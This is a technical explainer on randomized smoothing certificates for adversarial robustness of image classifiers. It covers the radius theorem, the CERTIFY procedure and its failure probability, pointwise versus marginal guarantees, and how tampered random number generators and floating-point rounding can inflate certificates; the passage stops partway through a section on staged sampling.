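# Probability over smoothing noise and probability over inputs in randomized smoothing certificates

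## Randomized smoothing and the probabilities it involves

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a classifier's answer on a given input will stay the same when somebody alters that input slightly. It turns an ordinary classifier into a second, noise-averaged one. For a given input, it can then return a certificate, which consists of a class and a radius around the input within which the second classifier always gives that class. Because the radius is computed from random samples, a certificate has a small chance of being false, which researchers usually cap at 0.001. This cap is a probability over the noise drawn while computing the certificate. People readily mistake it for other quantities, such as the share of inputs on which the system will err, which can differ from it by a factor of several hundred.

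### Adversarial perturbations and the smoothed classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier give a different answer. An attacker can nearly always find one for an image that a neural network classifies correctly. Researchers have proposed many training methods to defend against such attacks, but stronger attacks later broke most of them (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A failed attack on a defence is evidence about that attack only, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size, however the attacker finds it.

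Size here means Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

The starting point is a base classifier $f$, which can be any function from inputs to classes. Pick a noise level $\sigma$, add independent Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to every coordinate of the input $x$, and run $f$ on the result. On one noisy copy $f$ may return "dog", on the next "wolf". The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give:

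$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The classifier $g$ is deterministic, even though it is defined using noise. For a given $x$, the probabilities on the right-hand side of the definition are fixed numbers, so $g(x)$ is a fixed class.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, and one way to think about the method is that the large random change masks the small adversarial one. But more noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues measured 57 percent accuracy for $g$ at $\sigma=0.5$ and 44 percent at $\sigma=1$. At radius 2, however, $g$ was both correct and certified on 19 percent of images at $\sigma=1$, compared with none at $\sigma=0.5$. The base classifier also needs to be trained on noisy images, which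 ordinary training doesn't include. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows certified accuracy dropping sharply without such training.

### The radius theorem

Call the class that wins at $x$ the top class, $c_A$, and write $p_A$ for the probability that $f$ returns it on a noisy copy of $x$. This is the vote share. Cohen and colleagues proved that if $p_A>1/2$, then $g(x+\delta)=c_A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ shorter than

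$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). It converts a probability into the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that fraction of a normal distribution lies. At $p_A=0.5$ the radius is zero. With $\sigma=0.5$, a vote share of 0.6 gives a radius of about 0.13, 0.9 gives 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

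The reason is easiest to see with two classes. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and $f$ assigns a share $p_A$ of the cloud to $c_A$. An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud by $\delta$. Since we know only the vote share at the old centre, we have to consider the worst case, which is the $f$ with that share that gives $c_A$ the smallest share at the new centre. This $f$ assigns $c_A$ to exactly the points that the cloud leaves behind as it moves. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, these points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$.

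The problem now has only one dimension. Measured along $\delta$, the cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and for a share $p_A$ of it to lie on the near side, the boundary must stand $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of $x$. After the move, the share on the near side is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. The distance to the boundary is $R$. For the input with $p_A=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a perturbation of length 0.3 can pull the vote share down to 0.75 at worst, and $c_A$ still wins.

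With more than two classes, the argument also requires a bound on the runner-up's share. The usual choice is $1-p_A$, which gives the same formula, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still states the result in this form.

The theorem assumes nothing about the architecture or training of $f$. No larger radius can be proved from the vote share alone, because a half-space classifier can have the same vote share and change its prediction just beyond $R$. Real networks are seldom half-space classifiers, however, and Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which $g$ predicts the same class everywhere while the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero. $R$ is therefore a lower bound on the true distance to a change of class, and a stated radius somewhat above $R$ may still be correct.

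The theorem's premise involves a probability, but its conclusion does not. If we knew $p_A$ exactly, the certificate would be certain. Certificates have a failure probability only because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network.

### Four probabilities

Work with these certificates involves four different probabilities. Each is taken over something random while something else stays fixed, and most misreadings come from confusing what is random with what is fixed.

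| Probability | What is random | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share, $p_A$ | One draw of noise | The input, $f$ and $\sigma$ |
| Failure probability, $\alpha$ | All the noise drawn in one certification run | The input, $f$, $\sigma$ and the number of draws |
| Probability over inputs | The input and its true label, drawn from a distribution $D$ | The classifier |
| Confidence from a test sample | Which inputs land in the test set | The classifier and $D$ |

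The vote share is a property of the base classifier $f$ at one input. A share of 0.6 means that $f$ predicts a different class from $g$ on four in ten noisy copies of that input, which gives a small radius. It is not the probability that $g$ is right or that the certificate holds.

Because the true vote share $p_A$ is unknown, the certification procedure runs $f$ on a large batch of noisy copies of the input, computes a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ from the votes, and uses that bound in the formula instead. The procedure has a failure probability $\alpha$ because a bad batch can push the bound above $p_A$. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, treats $\alpha$ as the probability of this overestimate and gives $\alpha=0.001$ with 100,000 draws as standard practice. Cohen and colleagues state explicitly that the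 probability in their guarantee is over the randomness in the certification procedure, with the input held fixed.

The vote share $p_A$ and $\alpha$ both involve randomness in the smoothing noise. If $p_A=0.9$ at some input, $f$ assigns another class to one noisy copy in ten on average, however many copies are drawn. With $\alpha=0.001$, if we repeatedly drew batches of 100,000 copies and computed the lower bound on $p_A$ from each, the bound would exceed 0.9 in at most one batch per thousand on average. Whoever runs the procedure chooses $\alpha$ directly, but can change $p_A$ at that input only by training a different $f$ or changing the noise.

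With the probability over inputs, the input itself starts to vary. Accuracy is a probability of this sort, and so is certified accuracy in the definition given by *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021). For a predictor that returns a class $h(x)$ and a guaranteed radius $R(x)$, certified accuracy at radius $r$ is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ R(x)\ge r\big].$$

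Its value depends on the input distribution $D$, so a different camera, hospital or season can change it even when $f$, $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ stay the same.

Since $D$ is out of reach, people estimate such quantities on a finite test set, and the estimate brings an uncertainty of its own. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images and reported a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5. If those 500 count as a random sample, an ordinary 95 percent interval around the figure is about 4.4 percentage points wide on either side. More smoothing noise would not narrow it; more images would. (The same authors also derive a bound with a confidence level $1-\rho$ for the certified accuracy on a test set. There the images are fixed and the chance again lies in the certification noise, so $\rho$ does not cover the luck of which images were in the set.)

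### Pointwise and marginal guarantees

Write $\omega$ for all the noise drawn in one certification run, and $F(x,\omega)$ for the event that the run on input $x$ returns a false certificate, that is, a class and radius for which $g$ does change its prediction inside the radius. A pointwise guarantee at level $\alpha$ is the statement

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \Pr_{\omega}\big[F(x,\omega)\big]\le\alpha .$$

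A marginal guarantee at level $\alpha$, for a distribution $D$, is the statement

$$\Pr_{X\sim D,\;\omega}\big[F(X,\omega)\big]\le\alpha .$$

In the pointwise formula, "for every $x$" comes before the probability, so the bound must hold at every input, including the hardest one. The marginal formula takes the probability over both the input and the noise, so a hard input counts only in proportion to how often it occurs.

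Randomized smoothing as Cohen and colleagues set it up gives the pointwise guarantee, and the marginal one follows for any $D$ by averaging:

$$\Pr_{X,\omega}\big[F(X,\omega)\big]=\mathbb E_{X\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{\omega}\big[F(X,\omega)\,\big|\,X\big]\Big]$$
$$\le\ \mathbb E_{X\sim D}[\alpha]=\alpha .$$

The derivation assumes fresh noise, drawn independently of the input, but nothing about $D$. The inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, and an adversary may have chosen them, as long as the adversary could not see the noise beforehand. In this sense, $\alpha$ does limit a rate over inputs, namely the long-run share of certification runs that end in a false certificate.

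A low failure rate averaged over inputs does not guarantee a low failure rate on each input. If a procedure never errs on 99.9 percent of inputs and always errs on the remaining 0.1 percent, its marginal failure rate is 0.001, but its failure rate on each of the bad inputs is 1. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, make the same point with a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the effect of a drug. The ranges may be right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients.

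The highest failure rate a group can have depends on its size. If the group makes up a share $q$ of the population, then $q$ times its failure rate cannot exceed the overall failure rate, which is at most $\alpha$, so the group's own rate is at most $\alpha/q$. A marginal level of 0.001 thus allows a failure rate of 10 percent in a group that makes up 1 percent of inputs, and 100 percent in a group that makes up 0.1 percent.

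This also happens in practice, to a smaller degree. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) built a check that needs less computation and keeps its rate of false approvals below a chosen level on average over inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they set the level at 1.60 percent for clean images at radius 0.25 and measured 1.58 percent overall. The rate was 2.63 percent for trucks and 0.74 percent for dogs.

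For a procedure fixed in advance, a marginal guarantee that holds for *every* distribution $D$ is as good as a pointwise one, because $D$ could put all its weight on a single input. This argument doesn't extend to the usual marginal methods, which are tuned on a calibration sample drawn from the same $D$. Changing $D$ changes the procedure, so the argument doesn't show how a procedure tuned on the whole population performs on a single input. *RRISE* (2026), which predicts certified radii with a fast surrogate model, gives a guarantee partly of this calibrated kind.

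Smoothing can easily offer the stronger guarantee, which holds at each input, because its noise comes from a random number generator. Whoever certifies an input can draw 100,000 noisy copies of it from a fully known distribution, without relying on evidence from other inputs. In conformal prediction, the outcomes come from nature. A doctor sees each exact combination of age, history and symptoms at most once, and cannot rule out that a particular patient is an exception. Conformal prediction can therefore guarantee marginal coverage without assumptions about the distribution, but it cannot guarantee strict coverage at each input without making the predictions useless, a limit that *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates.

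### Stability and correctness

All of these guarantees concern false certificates. A certificate is a claim that $g$ gives the same class throughout a ball around the input. The class may still be wrong, because the radius theorem does not involve the true label.

Suppose $g$ is wrong on 400 of 1,000 inputs, but on every input, including those 400, $f$ votes for $g$'s class on at least 90 percent of noisy copies. Suppose also that each run returns a radius no larger than the theorem allows. Then all 1,000 certificates are true, but the error rate is 40 percent, and no choice of $\alpha$ would lower it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a more extreme example in which a classifier returns the same class for every input, with a vote share of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, and the accuracy is the share of inputs that belong to that class.

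Measured results are similar to the 40 percent example. Cohen and colleagues ran their prediction procedure, which estimates $g(x)$ from noisy copies of the input, on ImageNet with $\alpha=0.001$ and 10,000 noise draws per image. They compared each answer with the true label and with $g(x)$, which they estimated separately from 100,000 draws. The procedure returned $g(x)$ and matched the true label on 69 percent of images. On another 30 percent, it returned $g(x)$ but $g(x)$ was wrong. It abstained on 1 percent, and the share of answers that differed from $g(x)$ rounded to zero. These results are consistent with the procedure's guarantee, which limits how often it returns a class other than $g(x)$ but doesn't limit how often $g(x)$ is wrong.

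The same gap appears with actual certificates. For a large vision transformer on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 78.96 percent of images at radius 0.25, but only 55.23 percent were both certified and correctly classified, so about three in ten certificates were for wrong labels.

More stable predictions tend to be correct more often. *RAT* (2025) found, across several networks and datasets, that misclassified inputs lie closer to a change of class than correctly classified ones. Likewise, the share of the transformer's certified images with a wrong label falls from 35 percent at radius 0 to 19 percent at radius 0.75. A large radius is therefore some evidence that the label is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the classifier and the data, and the constant classifier's radius provides none.

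A further complication for security, which Cullen and colleagues stress, is that an input may already have been attacked before it is certified, and it can still receive a certificate. They conclude that the only reliable information a certification method now offers is the *absence* of a certificate. That seems too strong. If the certificate is true and the attacker moved the input by less than the certified radius, the original input lies inside the ball, so $g$ gives both inputs the same class. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers whose strength is known to be limited in this way. The certificate cannot rule out that the attacker moved the input further than the radius, or that $g$ misclassifies the original input.

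## Issuing one certificate and reading its failure probability

Cohen and colleagues call their certification procedure CERTIFY. It takes an input $x$, a base classifier $f$, a noise level $\sigma$, the number of noise draws and a failure probability $\alpha$. It either returns a class and a radius or abstains.

### The CERTIFY procedure

With the usual settings, a run has four steps.

1. Draw $n_0=100$ noisy copies of $x$, run $f$ on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess, $\hat c$.
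2. Set those votes aside. Draw $n=100{,}000$ fresh noisy copies and count the number $k$ on which $f$ returns $\hat c$.
3. From $k$, compute a lower confidence bound $L$ on the true share of noisy copies that $f$ assigns to $\hat c$.
4. If $L>1/2$, return $\hat c$ and the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(L)$. Otherwise abstain.

The second step takes nearly all the computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

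The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool from 1934 for estimating a proportion. Write $q$ for the true share of noisy copies that $f$ assigns to $\hat c$. The count $k$ then follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and success probability $q$. The lower $q$ is, the less likely a high count becomes, and $L$ is the value of $q$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability exactly $\alpha$:

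$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,L)\ge k\big]=\alpha .$$

If $k=0$, the bound $L$ is 0. $L$ exceeds the true share $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Let $k^*$ be the smallest count for which $\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,q)\ge k^*]<\alpha$. Because the tail probability rises with the share, $L$ exceeds $q$ exactly when $k\ge k^*$, which happens with probability below $\alpha$ by the choice of $k^*$.

The bound is one-sided because a false certificate can result only if $L$ is too high. If $L$ is too low, the radius is smaller than it could have been, or the run abstains. All of $\alpha$ can therefore be used to guard against a bound that is too high.

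Suppose that $\sigma=0.5$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, and that $f$ returns the guessed class on 90,000 of the noisy copies. The observed share is 0.9, the bound is $L\approx0.8970$, and the certified radius is

$$R=0.5\times\Phi^{-1}(0.8970)\approx0.5\times1.265\approx0.632 .$$

Putting the observed share into the formula would have given 0.641, so the allowance for sampling error lowers the radius by a little over 1 percent. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, it would have lowered the radius by about 4 percent, to 0.614. Making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller reduces the radius less than taking a tenth as many samples does. At $\alpha$ of one in a million, with the original 90,000 votes, the radius is 0.628. To avoid abstaining at $\alpha=0.001$, the guessed class needs about 50,490 votes out of 100,000.

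### Why a false certificate has probability at most alpha

An interval failure is the event $L>q$, which has probability at most $\alpha$. It remains to show that a false certificate can occur only when there is an interval failure.

Suppose the run returns a certificate and there is no interval failure. Then $1/2<L\le q$, so $f$ assigns more than half of all noisy copies to $\hat c$. No other class can have as large a share, which means that $\hat c$ is the top class and $q$ is the vote share $p_A$. By the radius theorem, $g$ returns $\hat c$ at every point closer to $x$ than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The returned radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(L)$, is no larger than this, so the certificate is true. Therefore

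$$\Pr[\text{false certificate}\mid\hat c\,]\ \le\ \Pr[L>q\mid\hat c\,]\ \le\ \alpha$$

for every class that the first batch might have suggested. Averaging over the possible guesses gives the same limit for the run as a whole.

The proof holds whether or not the guess is right. If the top class has a vote share of 0.6 and a single rival has 0.4, a batch of 100 votes picks the rival in roughly one run in fifty. The second batch then gives the rival about 40,000 votes, and the run abstains. Even a rival with a share of 0.49 would need a count more than nine standard deviations above its expected value to be certified.

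The proof does assume that the count in the second batch is still an ordinary binomial count once we know $\hat c$, so the two batches must be separate. If we used one batch for both steps, $\hat c$ would be the class that did best in that batch, and its count would tend to be too high. With a thousand classes that each have a share of 0.001, the bound for a class chosen in advance exceeds the true share in at most one batch in a thousand, while the bound for whichever class has the highest count exceeds it in about six batches out of ten.

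CERTIFY would abstain in that example anyway, because no class comes near one half. The test against one half also limits the harm from reusing a batch, since at most two classes can have shares close to one half. When two classes are nearly tied, a batch that happens to favour the true leader can give it too large a radius, and a batch that happens to favour the other can certify the wrong class. Each error has a probability of about $\alpha$, so the total can reach about $2\alpha$. With a separate first batch, the guess is already fixed, so only one of these errors is possible in a given run. The difference is small, but the separate batch needs only 100 extra draws.

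### The largest obtainable radius

The best possible outcome of the second batch is a unanimous vote, $k=n$. The probability of $n$ votes out of $n$ is $q^n$, so the equation for the bound becomes $L^n=\alpha$, and the largest radius a run can return is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.001$ the ceiling grows slowly as the number of draws increases.

| Draws, $n$ | Bound after a unanimous vote | Ceiling | Ceiling at $\sigma=0.5$ |
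|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of $4\sigma$ needs roughly $10^5$ draws. The formula gives about 218,000 draws for $4\sigma$ and about 24 million for $5\sigma$.

This ceiling comes from the sampling, not the classifier. Even if $f$ returned the same class for every input, so that the true radius was infinite, CERTIFY would report a radius of 1.91 at $\sigma=0.5$. Plots of certified accuracy against radius typically drop sharply at this point, but the drop does not show that attacks begin to succeed at that distance.

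### Before and after drawing the noise

Before the noise is drawn, the probability of drawing a batch that would produce a false certificate is at most $\alpha = 0.001$. The true vote share is fixed, so only the noise is random. After the run, nothing random is left. In the worked example $L$ is 0.8970, and the true vote share is either at least that large or it isn't. Voráček states explicitly that the probability attached to a confidence interval is a frequency over repeated use and gives no guarantee after the fact for any individual estimate.

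In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) put the probability of finding an adversarial example within the certified radius at less than 0.1 percent when $\alpha=0.001$. This is correct for a certification run that has not yet taken place, but it doesn't follow for a certificate already issued.

Suppose we knew that the vote share at an input was exactly 0.9. If the batch contains 90,000 votes for the class, the bound is 0.897 and there is no interval failure. If it contains 90,400, the bound is above 0.9 and there is one. Both certificates came from a procedure with $\alpha=0.001$, but the chance that the bound is too high is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

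In practice nobody knows the vote share, so assigning a probability to one particular certificate requires a prior, a statement of how likely the various vote shares were before the run. Suppose earlier evidence made a share of 0.897 99 times as likely as a share of 0.9 and ruled out everything else. A count of 90,000 is about 136 times as probable under 0.9 as under 0.897. After seeing that count, we should still assign a probability of 42 percent to 0.897, which is just below the bound of 0.89704. With a flat prior, which makes every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that the share is below the bound is just under 0.001. The loose reading can therefore be badly wrong for someone who already knew a good deal about the vote share, though it does no harm for someone who knew nothing about it.

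One could write, "We used a procedure that returns a false certificate in at most one run in a thousand, and on this input it returned radius 0.632." The one-in-a-thousand bound applies to the frequency among all runs, including those that end in abstention, not among the certificates issued.

### Why the true failure rate is usually lower

The limit $\alpha$ has slack in it, from several sources.

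The Clopper–Pearson bound is one reason the actual failure probability can be below $\alpha$. A batch of $n$ votes has only $n+1$ possible counts and therefore only $n+1$ possible bounds, so the chance that the bound exceeds the true vote share can't equal $\alpha$ at every share. It comes close to $\alpha$ at some shares and is lower at the rest. Voráček gives an example with two draws and $\alpha=0.05$, where the possible bounds are 0, 0.025 and 0.224. If the true share is 0.1, the bound exceeds it only with two votes out of two, which happens with probability 0.01 instead of the permitted 0.05. If the true share is above 0.224, the bound never exceeds it.

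With 100,000 draws, this matters only when the vote share is close to 1. At a vote share of 0.9, the chance of an interval failure is within about 3 percent of 0.001. At 0.9999, it is about 0.0005. Above 0.999931, it is zero, because even a unanimous vote gives a bound no higher than that.

Voráček closes the gap by adding one more random number, $W$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The randomized bound $L_W$ solves

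$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,L_W)>k\big]+W\,\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,L_W)=k\big]=\alpha .$$

At $W=1$ this is the ordinary bound for a count of $k$, and as $W$ falls to 0 it moves up to the ordinary bound for a count of $k+1$. The chance of an interval failure is now exactly $\alpha$ at every vote share. To prove this, fix the true share $q$, let $K$ be the random count, and let $a$ be the count at which the tail crosses $\alpha$, so that $\Pr[K>a]\le\alpha\le\Pr[K\ge a]$. A count above $a$ always gives an interval failure, and a count below $a$ never does. A count of exactly $a$ gives one when $W$ is at most $(\alpha-\Pr[K>a])/\Pr[K=a]$. The total probability is

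$$\Pr[K>a]+\Pr[K=a]\cdot\frac{\alpha-\Pr[K>a]}{\Pr[K=a]}=\alpha .$$

Voráček also shows that this bound is optimal, in the sense that no other valid interval more often excludes values below the true share.

The randomized bound is never lower than the ordinary one, so it gives radii at least as large for the same $\alpha$. But the radius now depends partly on $W$, which has nothing to do with the classifier. After a unanimous vote with 100,000 draws, the radius is $3.84\sigma$ if $W=0.5$ and $4.07\sigma$ if $W=0.01$. If $W$ is 0.001 or less, no share below 1 satisfies the equation and the radius is infinite. The randomized version suits somebody who wants the largest radii that a given $\alpha$ allows, but the ordinary one is better for anyone who regards the slack as a safety margin.

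A second source of slack is that an interval failure usually overstates the radius by very little. Take an input with a true vote share of 0.9, where the theorem allows a radius of 0.641. An interval failure requires about 300 votes more than the expected 90,000. An excess of about 450 votes, which occurs about once in a million runs, still gives a radius of only 0.645. That certificate would be false only if $g$ changed its prediction at a distance between 0.641 and 0.645 from the input.

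Whether an interval failure makes the certificate false depends on the shape of the classifier. With a two-class linear classifier, the theorem's worst case, the prediction changes just beyond a radius of 0.641, so every certificate issued after an interval failure is false. The limit $\alpha$ on the probability of issuing a false certificate therefore can't be lowered without knowing more about $f$.

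Neural networks tend to be further from the worst case. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17 percent of the images they tried, and within twice the radius for 53 percent. These figures suggest that $g$ often keeps its prediction well beyond $R$, though a stronger attack might have found adversarial examples for more of the images.

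CERTIFY also treats all the noisy copies that don't go to the top class as if they went to a single rival. Voráček measured the effect of this for a CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma=1$. Bounding the top class and the runner-up separately, with $\alpha$ divided between the two, raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. The ordinary radius is thus smaller than the same theorem allows, so many interval failures will still produce a valid radius. For a typical network, the true rate of false certificates is probably far below $\alpha$, but we can't say how far without knowing where $g$ changes its prediction.

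### Assumptions that alpha does not cover

The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise, exact arithmetic, and a base classifier that classifies each noisy copy independently of the others. The failure probability covers unlucky noise draws under those conditions. If one of them fails, the real rate of false certificates can be as high as 1, and a smaller $\alpha$ or more draws may not reduce it.

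The condition on the base classifier is the easiest to overlook. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a function that returns one class on its first million calls and another class afterwards. Its votes within a run would be unanimous but would not be evidence of its later behaviour. A less contrived case is a network whose normalization layers still use statistics of the current batch, as in training, so that its prediction for one noisy copy depends on the others in the batch.

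#### Random number generators

Software produces Gaussian noise from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program whose output is meant to look random. Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who can tamper with this program. They altered a widely used generator so that the noise was not quite Gaussian, then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 draws each and $\alpha=0.001$. Accuracy barely changed, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the attack. In the strongest setting, among images for which both generators led to the same predicted class, 28 percent had a certified radius at least 1.5 times the one obtained with the unaltered generator, and the largest ratio was 81.

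The 81-fold increase is less serious than it sounds because it started from a very small radius. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 10,000 draws, no run can return a radius above 0.80, so the honest radius must have been below 0.01. Some of the inflated certificates may also have been true, since the honest radius is itself conservative and Dahiya and colleagues only compared radii, without searching for adversarial examples inside the inflated ones. Still, raising an image's radius from almost nothing to 0.8 makes an obviously fragile case look secure, and $\alpha$ does not reveal the change.

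Detection depended on how much data the tests used. The subtlest manipulations mostly passed the relevant tests in the randomness suite published by NIST, the US standards agency, at the minimum input lengths NIST accepts. With a million bits of input, some of the tests detected every manipulated generator. Testing the final Gaussian samples for normality caught most of the manipulations. The manipulations that were hardest to detect were also weaker, with ratios of at least 1.5 for 7 to 9 percent of images. Anyone who issues certificates for others to rely on should therefore control the generator and test the noise itself with large samples.

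#### Floating-point rounding

Even an untampered generator runs on a computer that stores numbers to limited precision. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the result, and the set of possible results depends slightly on the original value. In exact arithmetic, the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap heavily, so the votes at one image carry information about the other. Voráček and Hein show that after rounding, the two sets of possible noisy copies can have almost no points in common. A base classifier that responds to these rounding traces can classify noisy copies of one image quite differently from those of its neighbour.

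Voráček and Hein built classifiers that do this. In one dimension, CERTIFY gives one of them a radius of 1.9 at a point, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.82. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, another classifier predicts the right class and receives a certificate of radius 3 on all 1,000 test images they considered, with $\alpha=0.001$. These certificates are false because each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Running CERTIFY again with new noise would give the same false certificates nearly every time. Voráček and Hein are mainly worried about a dishonest supplier who knows which images a regulator will test.

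Their remedy applies to inputs that take a limited set of values, as image pixels do. The program samples the rounded noisy pixel directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding Gaussian noise and then rounding. The only remaining assumption about the source of randomness is that it provides fair coin flips. On CIFAR-10, the average time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when all images shared the same noise, and to 31.7 seconds with fresh noise for each image. For the ordinary trained networks they tested, certified accuracy under the sound method was within about one percentage point of the usual figures, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The tests therefore gave no sign that rounding distorts certificates for networks that weren't designed to exploit it, although, as Voráček and Hein note, the lack of a counterexample is not a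 proof.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) reported successful attacks inside the certified radius of an ordinary small network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, with $\alpha$ set to 0.001. For each image, they looked for a perturbation that fools the base classifier, generated 1,000 tiny variations of it, and counted a success if any variation within the certified radius changed the smoothed prediction. The success rate reached 21.11 percent.

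Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result, and they doubt that rounding explains it. Jin and colleagues determined the smoothed prediction by a simple majority vote among noisy copies, without checking that the majority was large enough to be reliable. Such a vote only estimates $g$ and can differ from it by chance. Jin and colleagues also tried many variations per image, which made at least one such error more likely.

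Near the edge of the certified ball, the vote share may be only slightly above one half. If it is 0.55 at some perturbed image with two classes, a majority vote among 100 noisy copies picks the wrong class about 13 percent of the time. If 1,000 variations with similar shares were each tested with fresh noise, more than a hundred would look like successful attacks, although $g$ never changes its prediction. With 10,000 copies, this mistake is practically impossible at a share of 0.55 and occurs only where the share is much closer to one half.

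The success rates that Jin and colleagues report do fall in this way, from 21.11 percent with 100 copies to 4.79 percent with 10,000 at the highest noise level, and from 8.81 to 0.38 percent at a lower level. More copies reduce sampling error but don't make rounding more accurate, so most of the reported successes look like errors in estimating $g$. The experiment can't show whether rounding caused any of the rest. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability.

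The objection doesn't affect their attacks on other kinds of certificate. For linear classifiers, where the radius has an exact formula and needs no sampling, they found violations in about half of their randomly generated cases when they measured the perturbation with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower limit through every calculation. For smoothing, this would protect the final step from $L$ to $R$, but the constructions by Voráček and Hein exploit rounding much earlier, when the noise is added. Protecting that stage would require bounding how a deep network responds to every possible rounding error, and they find the standard bounds far too loose. Sampling the rounded values directly avoids the problem.

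## Sampling more, stopping early or trying again on the same input

CERTIFY's guarantee covers one bound, computed once from a number of draws fixed in advance. It does not cover running CERTIFY again with new noise because the first run abstained or returned a smaller radius than the user hoped for. As Voráček points out, someone who finds that 100,000 draws were not enough has already used the whole failure probability and has none left for another test.

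### How repeated tries add up

Suppose we run CERTIFY $k$ times on the same input with fresh noise, and each run has an interval failure with probability $\alpha$. The chance of at least one interval failure is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k .$$

At $\alpha=0.001$, this probability is 0.2 percent for two tries, 1 percent for ten, 9.5 percent for a hundred and 50 percent for 693. For small $k$ it is close to $k\alpha$. The probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so $k\alpha$ is an upper limit even when the tries are not independent.

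The rate of false certificates depends on how we use the tries. If we keep the largest of $k$ radii, a single bound that is too high can make the certificate false. For a two-class linear classifier, which is the worst case of the radius theorem, the rate of false certificates is then almost as high as the formula gives.

Rerunning only after an abstention raises the rate of false certificates for inputs near a tie. At a vote share of 0.9, the first run practically never abstains, so there is no second run and the rate stays at $\alpha$. On the decision boundary of the linear classifier, each run abstains about 999 times in 1,000, and any certificate is false because the prediction changes at an arbitrarily small distance. Someone who allows ten runs there gets a false certificate about 1 percent of the time. Someone who reruns until a certificate appears needs about a thousand runs on average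 and always gets a false one.

Checking the bound while votes are still being collected causes a similar problem. Successive bounds share most of their votes and tend to fail together, so the chance that at least one fails grows more slowly than the formula suggests. But it still approaches 1 if sampling never stops. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far running averages stray from their mean and implies that an ordinary bound recomputed after every draw will eventually exceed the true share.

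The simplest valid approach is to plan $k$ tries and run each at $\alpha/k$. In the earlier example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000 and $\sigma=0.5$, allowing for five tries lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.631. But we must fix the number of tries before seeing any results. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies whole sequences of decisions, similarly requires the user to fix the stopping rule before sampling. The user must also either choose the event independently of the samples used to certify it or use bounds that hold simultaneously.

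### Splitting alpha over planned stages

For most inputs, checking only whether the radius reaches some target $r$ takes far fewer than 100,000 draws. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact in a procedure with up to $s$ stages.

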